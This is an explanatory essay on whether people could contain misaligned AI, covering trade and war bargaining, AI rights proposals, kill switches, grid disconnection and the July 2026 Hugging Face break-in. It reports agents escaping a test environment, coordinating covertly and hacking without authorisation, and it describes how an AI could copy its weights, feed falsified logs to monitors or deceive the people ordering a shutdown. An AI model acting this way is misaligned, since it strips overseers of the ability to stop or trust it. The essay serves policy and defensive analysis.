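Some optimists argue that even misaligned AIs would do better by trading with people than by attacking them. For example, an AI that can get control of a pension fund's money by managing it well may have little reason to fight for it. Others expect institutions to adapt to AI and to limit the damage when it goes wrong. The economist Robin Hanson thinks artificial minds may well replace us, but doubts that this would have to be a disaster.

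### Why AIs might prefer to trade

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that if AIs improve slowly, they will spend a long time between being powerless and being unstoppable. During that time, an AI could lose everything by trying to seize the world, because people and other AIs would resist, but it could get rich legally by selling its work. Later, AIs might be able to defeat people easily, but people would then be no threat to them, so a war would bring the AIs little benefit.

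*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) builds a legal proposal on a similar idea. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think today's law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. A company owns its AI and may delete it at any time. If the AI's goals overlap 40% with the company's, and a new version's would overlap 80%, the company will replace it. The AI can't sign a contract, keep what it earns or sue anyone, so it has nothing to lose by rebelling.

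They describe the conflict as a game with invented payoffs. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing power to use as it liked. In the game, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. They don't think a right not to be shut down would work on its own, because it helps AIs only by making people worse off, so AIs would expect people to take it back.

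The rights would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could punish them with fines or bans from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves.

The game leaves out discounting, the usual assumption that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than a successful attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. That is about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but only about 3% if they trade weekly. The discount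 also has to cover the chance that the other side will attack or stop needing the trade.

Even when both sides would gain more from trading than from fighting, each has to trust the other to see this. If people expect AIs to attack, it is still in people's interest to attack first, and the same is true of AIs that expect people to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs the rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

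The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects that AI rights would stop people from shutting AIs down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* (2026) quotes him calling demands for such rights "a huge mistake", and replies that the law has always balanced one group's rights against another's. Bengio's objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because they would let AIs sue people who intentionally destroyed them. Salib and Goldstein admit that the rights might be very hard to withdraw once AIs were part of everyday life.

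### What happens when the balance of power shifts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though war wastes resources on both sides. He imagined two states that can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each at least $31. There is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, because they can share what the war would have wasted.

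The two sides might miss such a deal partly because each can hide its strength. If both states feel certain of winning, each will demand at least $80 of the $100. People and AIs could easily misjudge each other, since they have never fought and an AI may gain by seeming weaker than it is. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly for this reason.

A deal can also fail if one side is getting stronger, even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose AIs have a 0.2 chance of winning a war against people now and will have a 0.8 chance later. The winner gets everything at stake, valued at 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

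| | AIs' chance of winning | Value of war to AIs | Value of war to people | AI shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10% to 30% |
| Later | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 70% to 90% |

A deal is possible at both times. But people can expect 0.7 if they fight now and at most 0.3 if they wait. The AIs could promise to let people keep 70% forever, but the AIs would have no reason to keep that promise once they could get 0.7 by fighting. If people foresee this, they do better by fighting now.

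Powell (2006) showed that many failed deals, from civil wars to coups, have this structure. A deal fails when power shifts by more than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. If the shift is lasting and both sides are patient, this means roughly that

increase in the AIs' chance of winning > cost of war to people now + cost of war to AIs later

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.2, so the deal fails by a wide margin.

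People have a reason to strike first here, perhaps by banning the AIs or shutting them down, while the AIs would rather wait. If people don't see the shift coming, there may be no war, and they will later find that the best deal they can get is 30%. So a transition could stay peaceful throughout and still leave people with much less than they could have had.

A slow shift in power makes a deal easier because the AIs can compensate people while it is happening. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning a war rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, and they let people have everything until the rise is complete. If both sides discount the future by about 5% a year, people will prefer this deal to war as long as the rise takes at least 17 years. The minimum is 28 years at 3% and about 85 at 1%. People who care nearly as much about their grandchildren as about themselves are therefore the hardest to compensate.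 AIs that work for nothing already let people have nearly everything, so they can't offer much more.

Salib and Goldstein are right that trade helps, because a war would also destroy the gains from future trade. If that raised each side's losses from war above 0.3, a deal could survive the shift from 0.2 to 0.8. They also propose increasing AIs' losses from war directly, with an imperfect kill switch or a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. But the AIs' losses have to be high after they have become strong, when they are likely to need people least and to have had the most time to protect themselves.

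Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the proposal more plausible, but in neither case was one group about to stop needing the other. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite research suggesting that trade may support peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. They also note that large, rapid shifts in economic power between states are very rare. This is encouraging for ordinary politics, but it leaves few examples to learn from if AI causes such a shift.

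The same problem could arise between countries before any AI is strong enough to bargain for itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to build a superintelligence, because the rival couldn't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage afterwards.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

For trade to keep the peace in the long run, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AIs become better at every kind of work, because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost legal fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI might hire people to look after its servers so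 that it could use all its computing power for something it valued more.

But Alice would never pay Betty more than $500. If new software let Alice finish her return in one minute, she would pay at most about $17. Betty would still have a comparative advantage in tax returns, and both women could still gain from the trade, but Betty might not be able to live on what she earned. Similarly, an AI would pay a person no more than it would cost the AI to do the work itself, and that amount could fall below the price of food.

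Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this danger arises when AIs are short of something people need to survive, such as energy. An AI that could maintain its servers with less energy than a human worker needs would do the job itself and keep the energy it saved. If AIs were short of chips instead, they might pay people very well for work that would otherwise take up computing time, since nobody needs an AI chip to survive. Salib and Goldstein hope powerful AIs would solve their energy problem, perhaps with fusion, and leave chips as the scarce resource.

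Energy could become a problem early for office workers. If the New Carlisle data centre could run about 10 million digital workers on 1.1 gigawatts, each would use about 110 watts, roughly as much as a human body. But people also need farms, houses and transport, and world energy use averages about 2,400 watts per person. Once AIs can fully replace office workers, an AI company short of electricity will have little reason to use it to support human ones.

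People could live without wages if they owned enough land or shares, but comparative advantage doesn't protect their property either. It explains why trading is better than not trading, but doesn't compare trade to theft. Suppose an AI gains $1,000 a year from a farmer's work but could gain $10,000 a year by covering her field with solar panels. It will offer to buy the field, but if she refuses, she keeps it only if somebody enforces her rights.

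Barnett thinks AIs would want someone to protect people's property, because AIs would own property too and would worry that if the law let them rob people, other AIs might rob them next. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. AIs also become obsolete, so they might want the law to protect those who can no longer compete.

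This is a good reason to expect AIs to want some system of property rights, but that system could exclude people. The United States protected its settlers' land titles while taking land from Native Americans, and the settlers didn't conclude that their own farms would be taken next. Excluding people would be harder if they and AIs owned shares in the same companies and used the same courts, because an attack on one group's property would then endanger the other's.

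### Institutions that adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different grounds for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find its faults before too much depends on it. They accept that AI could transform society, as electricity and the internet did, and they call those technologies normal too. But they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

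Their more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), gives more weight to how quickly AI itself is improving. They expect rapid progress to continue but think that people and organisations will still limit how fast it changes society. For example, an AI might discover drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They also want society to have many defences against AI's risks instead of relying mainly on alignment. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, which broadly means the ability to withstand damage and recover from it.

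Resilience should work well against sudden disasters. A hospital with good backups might lose a day to a cyberattack instead of a month, and a country that detects new diseases early can contain an engineered one sooner. Like the measures Vermeer recommends, these defences work against any attacker, and an AI would have to be more capable to cause a catastrophe despite them.

Resilience helps less if AIs gradually take over decisions while everything continues to work. People would then have to change course, and some ways of doing that get harder as they rely more on AI. For example, a hospital might use an AI to schedule its staff and operations. If the AI works badly, the hospital can switch to another company's, and it will probably have more to choose from each year. In the first year, it can also go back to its human schedulers. Ten years later, they have left, nobody has trained successors,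 and the hospital may treat more patients than people could schedule. It can then only switch to another AI, which doesn't help if all of them have the same fault.

Governments also find it harder to restrict AI across a whole economy as AI companies grow richer and more voters depend on their services, and a society could lose the ability to do without AI. But regulators and engineers learn from each failure, so they should get better at fixing individual systems and could become very good at it.

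Institutions could deliberately keep the ability to work without AI. Hospitals already have paper procedures for days when their computers fail, and regulators require banks to hold capital that would otherwise earn them more. A government could similarly require hospitals and power companies to practise working without AI. The rule would have to cover all competitors, or exempt ones could lower their costs by keeping no human staff. It would also have to begin while experienced people were still available to run the practice and train others.

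Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every obstacle to AI. They want to know, for example, whether drug testing could be made faster so that patients benefit sooner. There is some tension in their position, because the delays that hold back AI's benefits also give people time to correct its mistakes. It makes sense to remove delays caused by paperwork, but it is riskier to shorten a trial that takes years because side effects take years to appear.

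They also doubt that AIs are as capable at open-ended work as at tasks with easily checked answers. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. This is some evidence against a very fast takeoff, but a hospital could still become dependent on an AI that can't write good research papers.

### Whether replacement would be a disaster

Hanson's optimism doesn't require people to stay in control, or even to survive as a species, because he thinks of advanced AIs as our descendants. Every generation replaces the one before it and changes its values, often in ways its ancestors would have hated. A medieval monk would probably be appalled by modern Europe, but few people today think it's a tragedy that his values didn't last. When others call a future without humans horrifying, Hanson asks whether they object to all change.

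Hanson and his critics can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it is bad. Both might accept Arnold's argument that selection will favour AIs that take as much as they can. Arnold considers that result a catastrophe, but Hanson might think it worse for people to prevent it by stopping their civilisation from growing and changing.

Some critics care most about the people alive now, who could lose their lives or independence. Others fear that AIs would not keep what makes human life worthwhile, such as friendship or humour. If AIs turned out to have no feelings, a universe full of them might contain nobody to enjoy it. Researchers might one day learn whether AIs can feel, but research couldn't settle how much it matters whether our descendants are human.

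People also disagree about how good a future would be in which nobody dies. Suppose AIs end up with 99.99% of the resources in the universe and people with 0.01%, which is still enough to make every person far richer than today. Someone who cares mainly about human lives could call this a great success, while someone more concerned with what happens to the rest of the universe could think it almost as bad as a violent takeover, unless the AIs used their share well.

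Hanson's comparison with children fits a replacement that takes many generations better than one that takes decades. Children usually inherit their parents' property after the parents have died. At the growth rates in the earlier example, AI-controlled capital would overtake everyone else's while most of today's owners were still alive. Parents also choose to have children, whereas a few companies are making the choice to build AI for everyone else. Someone could accept that distant descendants will be very different from us and still object to losing their home, vote or life to AIs in the next few decades.

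## Whether people could switch off an AI system

People can correct a transition that goes wrong only if they can still stop the AIs involved. Sceptics tend to assume that people could, because every AI runs on machines that somebody owns and supplies with electricity. A *kill switch* is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, such as revoking its accounts or cutting its power. Several kinds already exist, and how well they would work depends mostly on where the AI is running and whether the people who control those machines are willing and able to turn them off.

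### Where an AI runs

The sceptic's best point is that the most capable models run on a lot of hardware in known places. Nobody could hide a site like Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt data centre at New Carlisle. Companies also usually keep their best models in such buildings. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep their leading models on servers in the United States. Customers use them over the internet, so the *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up a model, stay in the country.

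A developer that controls the chips an AI runs on can shut it down even when it is doing damage on someone else's computers. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, their models presumably still ran on OpenAI's chips. If so, OpenAI could have stopped them without access to Hugging Face's systems. To avoid being shut down this way, an AI has to copy its weights to machines its developer doesn't control and run there.

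It wouldn't need another New Carlisle to do that. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sites that could run a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it, because running a model takes less computing power than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one or two servers with eight recent AI chips each. At the efficiency assumed earlier for OpenAI's digital workers, eight chips could do the work of about a hundred people.

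Much smaller models run on ordinary laptops, and nobody could switch off every laptop. The sceptic can reply that those models are also much weaker, so the AIs we can't switch off aren't the dangerous ones. This is true at any given moment, but the AIs we can't switch off are quickly becoming more capable. If the number of chips needed for a job fell as fast as its cost, about thirteenfold a year, a job that needs a thousand chips today would need about six in two years.

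Some developers also publish their models' weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. If openly available models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, a kill switch that depends on the developer protects the world from a given level of ability for only about four months.

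### Accounts, software, networks and chips

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes switches at many levels, from chips and buildings to software and communications. At each level somebody has the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, though it isn't always the company that developed the AI. Most switches can be used narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Broader actions cause more disruption to other people.

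The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, the company can block the account or its internet address. If an agent has escaped without the company's knowledge, people may have to use several broad switches together. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the trouble was coming from, what the least disruptive remedy was, who controlled it and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the remedy had worked. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, but they stay in one place, whereas an escaped agent could move to other computers while officials were answering these questions.

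The narrowest switches take away what an agent needs to act, such as a shopping agent's password or payment card. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the agent's credentials. But this works only on credentials somebody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues say that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators.

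A developer can also stop the model itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its procedure so that staff must pause any agent activity that sets off an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. Pausing by default is sensible because an AI gains nothing by keeping staff in doubt, but it depends on an alarm going off.

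Switches built into the chips would not depend on the developer. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests a "keep-alive" signal that every data-centre chip would have to receive each minute to keep working. An AI that moved to another data centre would still need the signal there, and a chip cut off from the authorities would stop working. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar chip that runs only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

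Chips already in use would be a problem for years. If the world's capacity to run AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year and every new chip had the mechanism, today's chips would make up about 22% of capacity after one year and 5% after two. But their total computing power would be the same as it is now, which is far more than a rogue AI would need. The countries with advanced chips would also have to agree on the mechanism. And whoever controlled the signal could stop everyone's AI, including a hospital's, so the key would be a target for thieves, hostile governments and rogue AIs.

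### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut users off from a leading AI. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

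Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without the public consultation that new rules usually need. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. The regulations may not cover such access. When a foreigner uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on American servers and the user receives answers, and it is far from clear that this counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

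The two sides also disagreed about the reason for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

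*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the models came back on 1 July and calls the administration's current arrangements a licensing system in practice. The administration has not published its framework for these decisions, so it is unclear which models the framework covers.

This episode supports the sceptic in the ordinary case. A company that controls its servers can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening without cutting off any electricity, and the government can make it do so even if the company thinks the order is a mistake.

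It is much weaker evidence about a rogue AI. The letter, as Anthropic described it, restricted who could use the models and did not tell the company to stop running them. Anthropic knew where the models were and could still control them, and there is no sign that either model resisted. If an AI had gone rogue, its developer might be willing to comply with such a letter but unable to do so.

### Cutting the electricity

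In a report for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI's power at short notice in that situation. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who would act | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
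| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force other companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Officials have to reach many companies and may miss a connection |
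| Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI would try to make all six chances to stop it fail together. It could deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false readings so that nobody thought anything was wrong. If each step worked four times out of five and they failed independently, all six would fail only about once in 15,600 attempts. But if the AI managed to make them fail together one time in ten, all six would fail at least that often, however well each switch worked.

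If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles to switching it off. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a middle-range case, in which a moderately dangerous AI runs on identifiable hardware. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile, it sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

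This AI is good at hacking and deception, but the story doesn't require it to be smarter than people in general. It also doesn't own or build anything. It has ended up in a building whose operator has little to do with it, under a contract with a firm that believes it is working properly.

The data centre's operator could presumably turn off the firm's servers within minutes if it believed the officials who called. But it might lose a customer and face a lawsuit if they were wrong, so it has some reason to ask for a court order, which would take time. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms won't act voluntarily. They consider disconnection from the grid a weak fallback at best.

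Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The rules date from a time when nothing happening by itself inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court to order the disconnection, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

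Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. One is that the agent may be hard to locate physically. Legal and institutional uncertainties add to the problem, as does backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid.

In Virginia, the grid has suddenly lost large amounts of demand from data centres. PJ Media's *Another AI Nightmare for the Electrical Grid* (2026) describes how data centres there switched automatically to backup power after a fault on a high-voltage line in February 2025. The sudden fall in demand could have badly damaged generators on the grid if its operator had not acted quickly. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that after a line failure outside Washington, data centres using 3.1 gigawatts left the grid in about 30 seconds, twice as much as in a similar event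 in 2024. Officials who wanted to cut off a very large site would therefore have to prepare the grid as well as deal with the site's backup generators.

Backup power delays a data centre's shutdown but doesn't make it impossible. Diesel generators are no obstacle if the operator is willing to turn them off. If the operator refuses, police with a court order could go in and do it, and the generators will run out of fuel unless somebody delivers more.

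Some new data centers won't need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would run mainly on their own power. A utility can't cut off sites it doesn't supply, but these sites still need fuel, and people control that too. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Oracle's 2.5-gigawatt Project Jupiter, which could delay the project by years. Refusing a pipeline is easier than closing one in an emergency, when other customers may depend on it. Still, the sceptic is right that an AI can't end its dependence on physical supplies just by leaving the grid.

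### Whether the AI would copy itself first

The Brown analysis covers only agents that couldn't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues add that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. They say that if an AI can do this faster than people can detect it and issue an order, switching it off is unlikely to work.

The copying could be fast. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours, and most people would need longer than that to find a lawyer and get before a judge. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be quick enough if the alarm went off when the transfer began. Developers can also limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days. Such a limit might help more than a faster court would, but it has to be in place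 everywhere the weights are stored. In the Brown scenario, they are in rented space belonging to a mid-sized firm, whose security is probably worse than the developer's.

If copies did spread, people would have to remove them faster than they multiplied. Suppose each surviving copy turns into *g* copies in a week, and people then find and remove a share *s* of the total. The number of copies falls only if

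*g* × (1 − *s*) < 1

If the copies double every week, people have to remove more than half of them each week. If they multiply tenfold, people have to remove more than 90%.

The AI couldn't keep up such growth for long. Each copy of a large model needs expensive chips, and the chips' owners would notice if someone used them without permission or hadn't paid the rent. An AI that spread slowly to avoid attention would be easier to outpace once people found it. Security engineers might also discover how the copies got in and close that route everywhere at once.

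Removing the last copy is harder. If people had an independent 95% chance of finding each of 50 sites, they would find all 50 only about 8% of the time. A single copy on one server wouldn't be enough to threaten humanity. But it could wait and try again, so people might have to treat it as a permanent nuisance, as they do computer viruses.

### Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone, quickly and with global reach, against an AI already spreading around the world. Vermeer, who worked on RAND's earlier extinction study, assumes an extreme case in which the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat and can function without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

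The most drastic of the three is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads exploding high above the Earth. The pulse creates high voltages in wires and other conductors on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field tenfold, so the pulse would induce only 50 volts in the same antenna inside. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more harm to the power lines that supply them.

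Each explosion would also produce a strong field, above 75% of the peak, over only about 100,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so to cover a tenth of it would take

(150,000,000 × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100 explosions. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each.

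Countries have enough nuclear warheads to attack an AI with an electromagnetic pulse, but other nuclear powers would probably mistake this for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse would also wreck the electricity and communications that people need to fight the AI. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover before people did. Vermeer points out that if people knew which buildings to target, they could cut the power to those buildings instead. A pulse therefore makes sense only when nobody knows where the AI is, which is also when it is least likely to work.

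Another possibility is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. The first uses the routing system, in which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements together, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably outside the United States, and the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once.

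The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 13 servers went down, other computers would keep using their stored copies of the data for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. People would then find the internet nearly unusable, but a rogue AI could still use the numerical addresses.

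Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could travel by satellite and over private connections. None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached. People would have to find and remove it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

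Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power the AI could otherwise use. "Hunter/killer" AIs would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. These hunters could have whole data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control, and one with strict limits might lose. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though they are highly speculative.

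Vermeer concludes that the existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread worldwide, and that governments should try to prevent such a crisis and plan for one with other countries beforehand. That seems right, but the study assumes an AI that has already escaped, spread and learned to do without people, and the sceptic thinks someone would have stopped it before then. Vermeer himself told Hall that a global shutdown would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but that local measures, where "you literally unplug a cable", could be enough for the incidents so far.

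### Laws that would require a kill switch

Since the summer of 2026, politicians have proposed several laws to make the local measures more dependable. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely.

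The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended AI behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing goals its developer and operator did not intend. The last of these is broad enough to let the government act before anyone has died. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, and later go to court, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. A company earning $100 million a day from a model might prefer to pay, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

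The bill would give an order like the June one to Anthropic a firmer legal basis, but it would help much less in the Brown scenario. It covers companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, so the mid-sized firm that ran the agent would probably be exempt. The developer might be large enough to be covered, but it had no control over the firm's copy. The bill would let the Secretary revise these definitions each year, and regulators could perhaps cover such cases by making developers keep an off switch in every copy they license. No such rule could work for models whose weights anyone can download.

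Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This criticism only partly applies to the House bill, under which companies would have to maintain working switches and the government would check that they had obeyed an order. But the bill gives the government no new way to disconnect a building whose operator won't cooperate.

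Lieu urged Congress in August to pass the bill before the end of the year, saying that AI models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It was still in committee in mid-September, when Hall reported on it. Feldgoise and colleagues point to two more proposals in Congress, a Senate bill and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Many leading developers are based in California, so the state could strongly influence what they build into their systems.

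The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in that title expresses an obvious objection, that a British switch would not stop a superintelligence in America. But an American AI that escaped might copy itself to a data centre in Britain, and American officials couldn't order anyone there to turn it off.

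## Whether people would notice in time and decide to act

The sceptic's fourth premise, that people would notice what an AI was doing and stop it, depends on four steps, any of which can fail. People have to notice that something is wrong, work out who or what is responsible, decide to act, and live with the consequences for as long as the danger lasts. The last two steps are separate because people can reverse a decision once its consequences start to hurt. A hospital might switch off a faulty scheduling AI on Monday and switch it back on by Thursday because operations are running late.

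### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, is probably the best-documented case of people going through these steps with real AI agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had left off some safeguards to see their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Some of the agents' tasks may have had no solution. The agents left their test environment, worked together and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents in contact with one another joined the attack.

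The dates below come from OpenAI's post and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared service. Security staff repair it, remove the agents' access and let testing resume |
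| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start coordinating again |
| 11–13 July (Saturday to Monday) | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
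| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times in the six weeks or so before the break-in. The team that saw the messages in May had perhaps the most important clue, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't realise that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI's post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says only that they "could have".

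The decision on 27 June is the most instructive, because the on-call staff did notice. They traced the alert to the right test and found that the agents were using the message board, but concluded that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The staff may have expected hacking from a hacking test and taken what they saw as a sign that it was going well.

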